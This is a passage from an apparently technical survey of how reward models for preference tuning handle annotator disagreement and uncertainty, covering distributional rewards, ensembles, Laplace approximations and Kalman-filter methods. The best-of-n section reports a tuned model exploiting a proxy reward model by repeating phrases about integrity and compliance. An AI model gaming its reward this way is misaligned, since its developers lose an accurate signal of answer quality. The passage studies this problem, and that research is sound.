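Language models used as judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a model given a standard judging prompt picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better, 73% of pairs where they agreed on the better one, and 43% of ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 65% of pairs where they agreed on the better one.

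### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already analysed what a single score does with conflicting votes. They call anything that influences a vote but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. It might be who the annotator is, or which instructions they followed. If $z$ is the hidden context and $u(a, z)$ the utility of answer $a$ in that context, then, leaving ties aside, the data show only the average

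$$p(a, b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a, z) > u(b, z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so a reward model scores the answer that mentions it about 1.4 lower. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility, but users' choices would be the same. They prove that no algorithm can always recover even the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, however many it gets.

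What the reward model recovers instead is a ranking by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to the other options. This holds when people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give any score to any answer. The ranking can contradict a direct vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

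| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% and 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% and 0% | 0.20 |

If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 but everyone prefers B to C, B can win more comparisons overall. In one such case, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited votes predicts a probability of about 42% that a person prefers A to B. The model is wrong about which option the majority prefers, and more votes would not correct it.

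Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If A's supporters pretended to rank B last, B's count would drop to 0.40 and A would win. Annotators who understood the system could shift the reward model this way, and no one could tell from the data that their votes were insincere.

### Giving each reward a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a distribution over utilities for each answer. In one version this is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted vote is

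$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The spread is supposed to show how much an answer's utility varies with the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues say explicitly that it does not measure uncertainty from limited data, and it need not shrink to zero however many votes come in. It represents disagreement, or anything else that makes votes conflict.

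They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the training data did not show which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness half alone, 77% for the harmlessness half and 53% for the two combined, so the spread reflected a conflict that nobody had labelled. Given one safe reply and one harmful reply to prompts designed to defeat safety training, a standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A version that used discrete utility levels did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by their mean utility, but only 13% of the time when it scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness.

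Votes alone leave the size of the spread undetermined, though. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted votes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the strength of each preference. Their model treats a utility difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Two pairs with the same mean difference of zero then look quite different:

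| Spread of the difference | Strongly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (indifference) | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 (disagreement) | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

As plain votes, both would be even splits.

With this training, AUROC for finding divisive pairs rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the models predicted votes as accurately as before. A classifier that predicts how annotators will distribute their 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best model on each dataset scored about 0.16 higher than a standard reward model. The original Gaussian method, trained only on which answer won, scored 0.549 and 0.573 on the two datasets and was much less accurate at predicting preferences. Even 0.648 is modest, since a model at that level would rank a divisive pair below one that annotators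 agreed on about a third of the time.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale with two extra labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is about 4. Reward models trained this way were usually more accurate than standard ones on two benchmarks. But the labels in these experiments came from other reward models and language-model judges, so they resolve the mathematical ambiguity but add no information about how much people differ.

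A Gaussian has a single peak, but the distribution of opinions may have two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps, and uses a reward model that can represent several peaks. This model predicted multiple peaks more often on examples where annotators disagreed more, whereas the standard models did not respond to disagreement in this way.

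Another option is to use several ordinary reward models and count how many prefer each response. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a set in which the share of models preferring A matches the share of annotators who do. Five models could match a 60-40 split exactly if three preferred A and two preferred B, while a single model's ranking would represent the split as unanimous. They prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ models are enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, and the sets they trained had lower error than the best possible single ranking.

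The members of such a set need not correspond to real groups of people. If half of annotators want brief medical answers and half want brief legal answers, the vote shares are identical whether or not the two halves are the same people. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same vote shares when annotators' identities are removed. A model can therefore learn how divided people are on each question without being able to predict a person's answer to one question from their answer to another.

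### Can a language model predict disagreement when asked?

A tuned assistant might register disagreement between people even if its reward model did not. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models of 8 to 671 billion parameters predict what proportion of annotators would choose each label for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared models tuned on human feedback, with and without step-by-step reasoning, with DeepSeek-R1 and related models. These come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check.

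On contested items, the verifiable-reward models came closer to the human split in only 18% of matched comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. The models tuned on human feedback came closer with reasoning than without it in 70% of comparisons. In a small sample of hate-speech and emotion examples, Ni and colleagues found that responses from the verifiable-reward models usually treated the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, whereas responses from the models tuned on human feedback discussed how people's backgrounds might differ.

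The results for chatbot answers, which come from HelpSteer2, are the most relevant to preference tuning. These are averages over model sizes, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Correlation between predicted and human variance, random pairs | Average error in the predicted share, contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on human feedback, direct answer | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Tuned on human feedback, with reasoning | 0.18 | 0.20 |
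| Tuned on verifiable rewards | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on human vote shares | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The correlations are weak. On the contested pairs, between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so always predicting an even split would have been off by at most 0.17. All three groups of prompted models had larger errors than that. ModernBERT had a low error but zero correlation, which suggests that it predicted something close to an even split every time.

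The study tested no models from before tuning, so it doesn't show whether human feedback improved or damaged the ability. Its models also date from 2024 and early 2025. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) again found that prompted language models fail to recover the structure of human disagreement, even with step-by-step reasoning.

### Confidence about facts is a separate matter

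Claims that preference tuning makes models overconfident usually concern facts. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. This is little evidence about preferences, because a model's confidence could match its accuracy on chemistry questions even if it can't predict whether its user wants a long explanation. Ni and colleagues add that the scores for these two abilities can conflict. If 60% of annotators choose a label, a model that names that label with full confidence is correct and perfectly calibrated about the majority, but its answer doesn't reflect the 40% who chose differently.

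KL-regularised training can produce overconfidence about facts by the same mechanism that exaggerates majorities. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these match how often each is right. If training rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and the model can't distinguish the questions where A is right from those where B is, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$ and writes A 92% of the time, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

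*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same benchmark questions for each. In the table, error detection is the chance that the model is more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 16.3 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 | 0.879 |
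| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.6% | 13.5 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 0.785 |

The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the claim that neither reinforcement learning nor DPO repairs calibration nearly as well as supervised training does. They go further and conclude that both methods damage calibration, but calibration error fell under both, partly because accuracy rose. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment had no undamaged baseline. The training questions also had right answers, so the DPO result concerns the algorithm and not human feedback.

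The starting model's confidence was close to all-or-nothing. On trivia questions, it gave its own answer less than a 10% chance of being right in 25% of cases and at least a 90% chance in 69%, although only 54% of its answers were right. Only about 6% of its answers fell between those levels, compared with about 82% after supervised fine-tuning.

### Narrower outputs do not show agreement

Tuned models also write less varied text. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 outputs per prompt. They measured the *branching factor*, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The tuned version's branching factor was lower in every comparison, by 6% to 82%.

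If this narrowing reflected agreement about what makes a good answer, one would expect much more of it in mathematics than in fiction, where tastes differ. The results don't show that pattern:

| Model | Mathematics | Story writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.23 to 1.16 (−6%) | 4.03 to 2.11 (−48%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.31 to 1.51 (−72%) | 8.24 to 3.07 (−63%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.98 to 1.15 (−77%) | 8.68 to 2.16 (−75%) |

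Cheng and colleagues caution against treating a lower branching factor as a simple loss of diversity. Tuned models often write longer texts, which gives them more places to vary. After tuning, the total entropy per output rose by 29% for Gemma's stories but fell by 64% for Llama's. The remaining variation also affects meaning more. The link between entropy per token and the difference in meaning between outputs was nearly three times as strong in tuned models as in base ones.

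Instruction-tuned models have usually had both supervised training and preference tuning, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the narrowing. Even without that problem, a wide range of stories would not be evidence that the model encodes a range of tastes, because the spread of its outputs also depends on $\beta$ and the starting model.

### Does preference tuning discourage clarifying questions?

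Asking the user is the most direct way to act on uncertainty about what they want. Preference tuning may discourage this because annotators usually compare single replies, and a question looks unhelpful beside an answer if nobody sees the better answer that would have followed. In the off-switch game, waiting is useful because the human's response improves the outcome. Comparing single replies leaves that benefit out of the reward.

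Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from language-model judges, which developers also use in place of annotators when training models. On deliberately underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. If a developer used these scores directly as rewards with $\beta = 1$, the gap of 1.54 would multiply the odds of answering rather than asking by about 4.7.

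They also used their distributional reward model to identify the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Among these were six cases where the request was ambiguous and a model asked for clarification, and the benchmark's judge ruled against the clarifying question in five of them. Six cases is a very small sample, and covering several interpretations may sometimes serve the user better than asking a question.

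These results show a penalty that could train a model to stop asking clarifying questions, but not how much it has changed any assistant's behavior. Measuring that would require giving a model the same ambiguous requests just before and just after preference tuning and counting its questions. The test should also include clear requests, because a model that asks questions about every request isn't tracking uncertainty.

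## What changes when a reward model is given explicit uncertainty?

An ordinary reward model's scores can't distinguish an even split from no votes, so several research groups have added a second output for epistemic uncertainty. They hope to use it to ask annotators better questions and to resist over-optimisation. (The distributional rewards in the previous section also have a spread, but it represents disagreement and need not shrink as votes come in.) If the extra output improves results, that is some evidence that the ordinary score lacked the information. The strength of that evidence depends on where the added uncertainty comes from.

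### Ensembles

Gopalan's *Towards Reliable Alignment* describes ten reward models trained independently on one standard preference dataset. The models gave considerably different scores to the same harmless question and answer about Superman, and the paper reports that such differences are common across a large test set. An ensemble uses the average of its members' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

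Training many full models takes a lot of compute, so ensemble members often share one frozen language model. One design in *RewardUQ* trains 20 small networks, or heads, on the language model's internal representation of an answer (its embedding). The training loss adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first keeps each head near its own random starting weights, so that the heads' rewards still differ on questions the data don't cover. The second pulls all rewards towards zero. Without it, one head could score every answer five points higher than another, which would inflate the spread without changing the head's predicted votes.

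In the vote example, suppose each ensemble member starts with a different random reward gap, with variance 1 across members, and a penalty of matching strength pulls the gap back towards that start. With no votes, the variance stays at 1. After 100 evenly split votes, each member's gap shrinks to about 1/26 of its starting value, so the variance falls to about 0.0015, while the posterior variance is about 0.038, or 26 times larger. As with the repeated training runs discussed earlier, the members agree too closely because they all trained on the same votes. If each member instead trains on its own random resample of the votes (bootstrapping), the resampling adds noise and the variance becomes $(1 + 25)/26^2 \approx 0.038$, which matches the posterior variance. *RewardUQ* lists some earlier reward-model ensembles that used bootstrapping, but trains its own members on the same dataset.

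*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) gets many scores from one network of about nine billion parameters. Its reward model takes an extra input, a whole number from 0 to 100. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary score, and the other values give alternative scores whose spread represents the model's uncertainty. The components added to produce these alternative scores are small compared with the rest of the network, and the method uses their output to choose which answers to show annotators.

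### A Laplace approximation around a trained model

The Laplace approximation leaves ordinary training alone and computes a covariance afterwards. For a reward model whose final layer is $r = \theta^{\top} z$, where $z$ is the embedding of an answer, it works as follows:

1. Train the final layer as usual, with a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$.
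2. Go back through the $n$ comparisons and add up the curvature that each one contributes at the trained weights:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, \Delta z_i \Delta z_i^{\top}$$

3. Use $H^{-1}$ as the posterior covariance.
4. Give a new answer with embedding $z$ the variance $z^{\top} H^{-1} z$.

Here $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted vote. The terms in the sum are the Fisher information that a Kalman filter would add vote by vote, except that the Laplace approximation evaluates them all at the final weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) extends the method to reward models tuned with LoRA, replacing $z$ with the gradient of the reward with respect to the LoRA weights.

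Practical shortcuts can change the width substantially. *RewardUQ* drops the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ so that it can update $H$ without revisiting old comparisons. In the vote example, this raises the precision after 100 even votes from the correct 26 to 101. The paper's formulas also use the average loss to train the weights but the summed loss to compute the covariance, with the same $\lambda$ in both. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda = 0.01$, the training loss implies a prior precision of 620, while the covariance implies 0.01. Neither shortcut necessarily hurts accuracy, but both make the result harder to interpret as a posterior.

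### PreferenceEKF: a Kalman filter in 200 dimensions

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) runs an extended Kalman filter on the votes themselves. The tests are in simulated control, not language, so each comparison is between two short recordings, for example of a simulated robot running or a robotic hand twirling a pen. The reward model is a network with only a few thousand parameters, and the simulator's true reward generates the votes, with some deliberate errors.

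Even a small network would need a covariance with millions of entries, so PreferenceEKF restricts the filter to a subspace:

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps of SGD, saving the weights after every step.
2. Discard the first 20 sets of weights and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the weights moved, and collect 200 of them in a matrix $A$.
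4. Write the network's weights as $\theta = \theta_* + A u$, where $\theta_*$ is the last saved set of weights and $u$ is a vector of 200 numbers. Start with a Gaussian belief about $u$ that has mean zero and variance 0.07 in each direction.
5. Choose a comparison, obtain the vote, update the mean and covariance of $u$ with the filter's equations, and discard the vote. Repeat this 60 times.

The covariance has 40,000 entries and takes about 160 kilobytes. Within the subspace it shrinks as votes accumulate, even when they split evenly, so the method can pass the opening test. Outside the subspace, the variance is zero no matter how little evidence there is. Taking the directions from SGD may make this worse, because training on eight comparisons moves the weights mainly in directions that affect those eight. Random directions don't have that bias, and in a test on one task they matched or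 beat the SGD directions once the subspace was large enough.

The width of the filter's uncertainty estimate also depends on tuning. Ollivier's theorem sets the observation noise to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, which gives 0.25 at even odds. Zhou and Biyik instead use a constant 0.07, which they chose by trying several values, and they found that performance was sensitive to it. With this constant, each vote at even odds adds at least 0.89 to the precision, compared with 0.25 under the theorem. At a predicted probability of 99%, each vote adds less than a third of what it would under the theorem.

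PreferenceEKF chooses each comparison by estimating the information gain $I(Y; \theta)$, the epistemic part of the uncertainty about a vote. It draws 100 values of $u$, converts them into 100 networks, and uses each network to predict the votes on candidate pairs from a pool of 150,000. Suppose half the networks give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which carries one bit of uncertainty, but each network's prediction carries only 0.47 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the gain is zero, so the method avoids questions on which votes would stay split however many were collected.

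Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network), a Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer's weights. The table shows how quickly each method learned to predict votes across 12 tasks. It gives differences in the area under the learning curve, and a positive number means the first item did better.

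| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF, chosen against random comparisons | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble, chosen against random comparisons | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF against ensemble | 0.05 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF against Laplace | 0.21 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF against dropout | 0.25 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF against last-layer sampling | 0.01 | 0.064 |

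PreferenceEKF learned faster than three of the four alternatives and about as fast as last-layer sampling. It also ran much faster, taking 12 minutes compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling, and was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. Most of the speedup comes from updating on only the latest vote instead of retraining on all votes so far, as the other methods do. In a calibration test on one task with three runs, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities), behind the ensemble.

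PreferenceEKF did nearly as well with random comparisons as with comparisons chosen by information gain, so most of its advantage must come from something else. It also uses its uncertainty by averaging predictions over draws from the posterior, but the experiments don't separate the benefit of this averaging from the benefit of fitting 200 numbers instead of thousands.

When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated votes with crowd-sourced human votes, no method predicted the human votes well, and choosing comparisons didn't beat selecting them at random for any method. They suggest that the annotators wanted different things, whereas a single Gaussian suits one person's preferences. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of language models.

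### RewardUQ and the quality of error bars

Most papers on uncertain reward models report only whether the uncertainty helped with some later task. *RewardUQ* examines the error bars directly. It gives each answer a lower and an upper reward, $r - \beta u$ and $r + \beta u$, where $u$ is the method's standard deviation and $\beta$ a scaling factor (unrelated to the KL coefficient). The highest plausible probability that A beats B then comes from A's upper reward and B's lower one:

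$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\bar{r}_A - \underline{r}_B\big)$$

The expected bound calibration error measures how far actual win rates exceed these upper limits on average, after grouping similar predictions. It penalises only limits that are too tight, so a model that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

A second measure therefore rewards confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. Let $w$ be the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, $c_T$ the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and $c_F$ the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. The ranking score is

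$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{c_T}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{c_F}{(1-w) + \alpha w}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ in the main comparison. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and is confident on half of its correct rankings and a fifth of its wrong ones. Its score is $0.40/0.84 - 0.04/0.36 \approx 0.37$. If we remove the error bars, so that every ranking counts as confident, the score *rises* to $0.80/0.84 - 0.20/0.36 \approx 0.40$. A higher ranking score is therefore weak evidence of better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by applying calibration limits before it uses the score to choose each method's settings.

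The study compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters;
- a DPO-trained model evaluated with 20 random dropout patterns;
- a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Laplace method with the shortcuts described above.

The paper trains reward models with each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. No method was consistently best. The underlying model's size and initialisation mattered most. The Bayesian head and the small-head ensemble, which rely on frozen embeddings, did much better with embeddings from a model already tuned on 26 million preference pairs than with those from a general-purpose language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

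This finding makes sense for methods that keep the embeddings fixed, because they can represent uncertainty about how to weigh an answer's features but not about whether those are the right features. If two answers have the same embedding, the predicted difference in their rewards is zero and so is its variance, even if people prefer one of the answers.

Another limitation is that the intervals treat each answer's reward separately, while votes inform only the gap between rewards. In the earlier example of two answers with separate rewards, 100 evenly split votes left a variance of about 0.04 for the gap but 0.51 for each reward. With $\beta = 2$, the separate intervals after these votes allow a probability between 5% and 95% that A wins the next vote, barely narrower than the 2% to 98% they allow with no votes at all. An interval computed directly for the gap would run from 40% to 60% after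 the same 100 votes.

The confidence measure also doesn't separate the opening cases. After an even split among 100 people, the two answers should have nearly the same reward, so their intervals overlap even if they are narrow. The prediction therefore counts as unconfident, just as it would with no votes and very wide intervals. *RewardUQ* doesn't vary the number of votes on a question while holding the split fixed, so it can't show whether any method's uncertainty tracks the amount of evidence.

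### Over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling

The clearest practical benefit is in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing $n$ raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers by about 1.25. With 12,500 answers, it would overrate the highest-scoring one by about 1.95.

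Yang and colleagues tested whether Laplace-LoRA reduces this effect. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained a proxy of 70 million parameters on its preferences. A language model of 1.4 billion parameters then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Before ranking the answers, they lowered each proxy score by a multiple of its uncertainty:

$$\tilde{r} = r - k\Lambda \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde{r} = r - k\sqrt{\Lambda}$$

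where $\Lambda$ is the Laplace variance and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the ordinary proxy, the gold score of the chosen answers eventually fell as $n$ grew. Both penalties reduced the decline, the variance version perhaps slightly more. The penalties also grew at high $n$, as expected if strong selection finds answers unlike the training data. In an extreme example from reinforcement learning, a tuned model repeated phrases about integrity, compliance and quality when asked to name a company that gives back to the community. The proxy scored this answer at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

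An ensemble that averaged its members' scores, with no penalty for uncertainty, also clearly beat the single proxy. Adding Laplace penalties improved it further. Some of the benefit of an ensemble therefore comes from a better average, so a gain from ensembling isn't by itself evidence that the uncertainty estimates are useful.

The variance that Yang and colleagues give the combined method is also hard to interpret. They treat the ensemble members as independent, so the variance of the combined prediction is the average member variance divided by the number of members. Five members with a variance of 1 each would have a combined variance of 0.2, as if five times as many people had voted, even though all five learned from the same preferences. The formula also leaves out the spread between the members, which an ordinary ensemble uses to estimate its uncertainty.

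A penalty for uncertainty changes which answer is chosen only if some answers are more uncertain than others. If a prompt is so unfamiliar that every answer to it has the same variance, subtracting that variance doesn't change the ranking. To act on its uncertainty, the system would then have to do something other than choose the top-ranked answer, such as ask the user or collect more comparisons.

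### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers. The method draws a score for each from its posterior and takes the highest-scoring answer as the first of the pair. It chooses the second by balancing how strong an answer is with how uncertain the predicted outcome against the first is. A parameter $\alpha$ sets this balance, from 0 (only uncertainty) to 1 (only strength).

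They tested this on a 70-million-parameter model, with another reward model in place of human annotators. The table shows how accurately the resulting reward models predicted unseen preferences:

| Choice of comparisons | 1,400 comparisons, average of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Only uncertainty ($\alpha = 0$) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Balanced ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
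| Only strength ($\alpha = 1$) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat random choice. With 1,400 comparisons, though, the three settings in the table were almost tied, and with 3,500 the best one ignored uncertainty when picking the rival. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is accurate enough. The single run may also be noisy, since random choice did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400. The results support choosing comparisons with this method, but they give less support to the idea that the Laplace variance makes it work. The practical version of one-pass reward modelling, discussed earlier, also gained a little from active selection, even though it had dropped the matrix that measured uncertainty.

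*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection in online DPO, where the model being tuned keeps writing new answers for a judge to compare. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. Its clearest benefit was stability in one small model, Gemma-2B. When this model was trained for harmlessness with random selection, some runs collapsed, which lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge, whereas with active selection the score fell by almost nothing.

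Oh and colleagues tested only one strategy, which selects the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest DPO margins. It doesn't use a posterior over rewards. The margin can be zero both when votes on a question are evenly split and when there are no votes, so selecting by margin doesn't distinguish these cases. The result is evidence against relying on output entropy and margins to choose comparisons, and against expecting large gains from selection in general. They didn't test whether a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would help.

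### Inference from examples in the prompt

A reward model can also take evidence from its input instead of from training. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put example comparisons in the prompt and keep the weights fixed. The model's outputs define a Beta distribution over the probability $q$ that people prefer one answer to another:

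$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\; (1-\mu)\tau\big)$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual Bradley-Terry prediction, and the concentration $\tau$ acts as a count of evidence. This format represents the opening cases exactly. The mean is 0.5 both with no votes and with an even split among 100 people, but $\tau$ is 2 in the first case and 102 in the second.

Increasing the number of examples from 1 to 64 raised accuracy on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, from 60.5% to 70.8%. Hong and colleagues also reversed the labels on a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its choices on the same fraction of new moral dilemmas. The two fractions differed by an average of 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64, so the model's choices roughly matched the proportions of the preferences in the examples.

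These tests concern the predicted preference, not its concentration. The training loss rewards predictions that fit the observed vote and penalises distance from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. Hong and colleagues prove that the best concentration for a training pair is

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}$$

With their preferred $\lambda = 0.1$, one example implies a concentration of 12, whereas exact updating on one vote from a flat prior would give 3.

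The formula includes the number of examples but not their relevance. Suppose a prompt contains 16 comparisons of recipes and then asks an unrelated legal question. If the comparisons leave the vote at even odds, the same loss is lowest at $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 162$, a standard deviation of about 0.04. One would expect the same distribution after seeing strong evidence of an even split. A trained network may not reach this optimum, but the loss pushes it to become more confident as the number of examples grows, whatever they are about.

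### Recoverable from the data, or represented by the model?

Cercola and colleagues say that standard training gives a point estimate of the reward parameters but no measure of uncertainty. Yet their method, like that of Yang and colleagues, starts with a model trained in the standard way and obtains a useful covariance. One might conclude that the trained model already contained the uncertainty.

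The opening example shows why that doesn't follow. Training produces the same model whether 100 people split evenly or nobody voted, but with a prior variance of 1, a Laplace approximation gives the reward gap a variance of 0.038 in the first case and 1 in the second. Since the weights are identical, the difference can only come from the comparisons the developer supplies again when computing $H$. Swapping the two datasets before that step would swap the variances without changing either model.

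The uncertainty can therefore be recovered from the model and its training data together, but the model itself doesn't represent it. In a real network, the model contributes its embeddings, which determine which new answers resemble the ones people compared. This may be why initialisation mattered so much in *RewardUQ*. But the training data is still needed to know which answers people compared.

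The methods differ in what a developer has to keep in order to use the uncertainty after training:

| Method | What contains the width | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Differences between the members | Every member |
| Laplace approximation | Curvature computed from the data | The curvature matrix, or the data |
| PreferenceEKF | Covariance in the subspace | The covariance and the directions $A$ |
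| IVON | A variance for each weight | The variances |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Trained components of the network | The network |
| Hong and colleagues | The network's response to its prompt | The network and the examples |

Only the networks in the last two rows can output a width themselves, and researchers designed both to do so. None of the six rows is an example of implicit tracking.

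Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the final score, so the success of the Laplace penalty shows that the score lacked useful information about its own reliability. This doesn't rule out that the network's activations contain some trace of how familiar an answer is. The penalty would help in either case, because ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling never uses such a trace.

A language model doesn't automatically learn the uncertainty of the reward model used to train it. If a developer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reward before fine-tuning, the language model receives only the reduced number. An answer with a reward of 1 and no penalty has the same effect on training as one with a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2. The tuned model may become less likely to write answers whose rewards were uncertain, but its training signal doesn't distinguish answers that people dislike from answers that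 nobody has judged.

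## Can a tuned model hold beliefs about one user's preferences?

So far, the uncertainty has been about what people in general prefer, and the evidence has been votes that change a model's weights. With a new user, the uncertainty is about what that person wants. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it can learn about the user only through its activations. Those activations could update according to Bayes' rule even if the optimiser that trained the weights kept no record of uncertainty.

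### How fixed weights can compute a posterior

Suppose each user has a personal probability of choosing a brief answer over a thorough one, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer trains a network on many users' histories to predict each user's next choice. For a user who has chosen the brief answer $b$ times out of $n$, the prediction with the lowest expected log-loss is

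$$\frac{b+1}{n+2}$$

This is the posterior mean from the opening example, so the prediction changes a lot after a new user's first choice and hardly at all after one more choice from a user who has already made 100 evenly split ones. A network that has learned this formula doesn't need a covariance for its own weights, whether they were trained with plain gradient descent or Adam.

*Everything Is Prediction*, an overview of machine learning as Bayesian inference, gives the general form. Let $z$ be something hidden that varies from one text to the next, such as a user's tastes. The best prediction of the next item is then

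$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, dz$$

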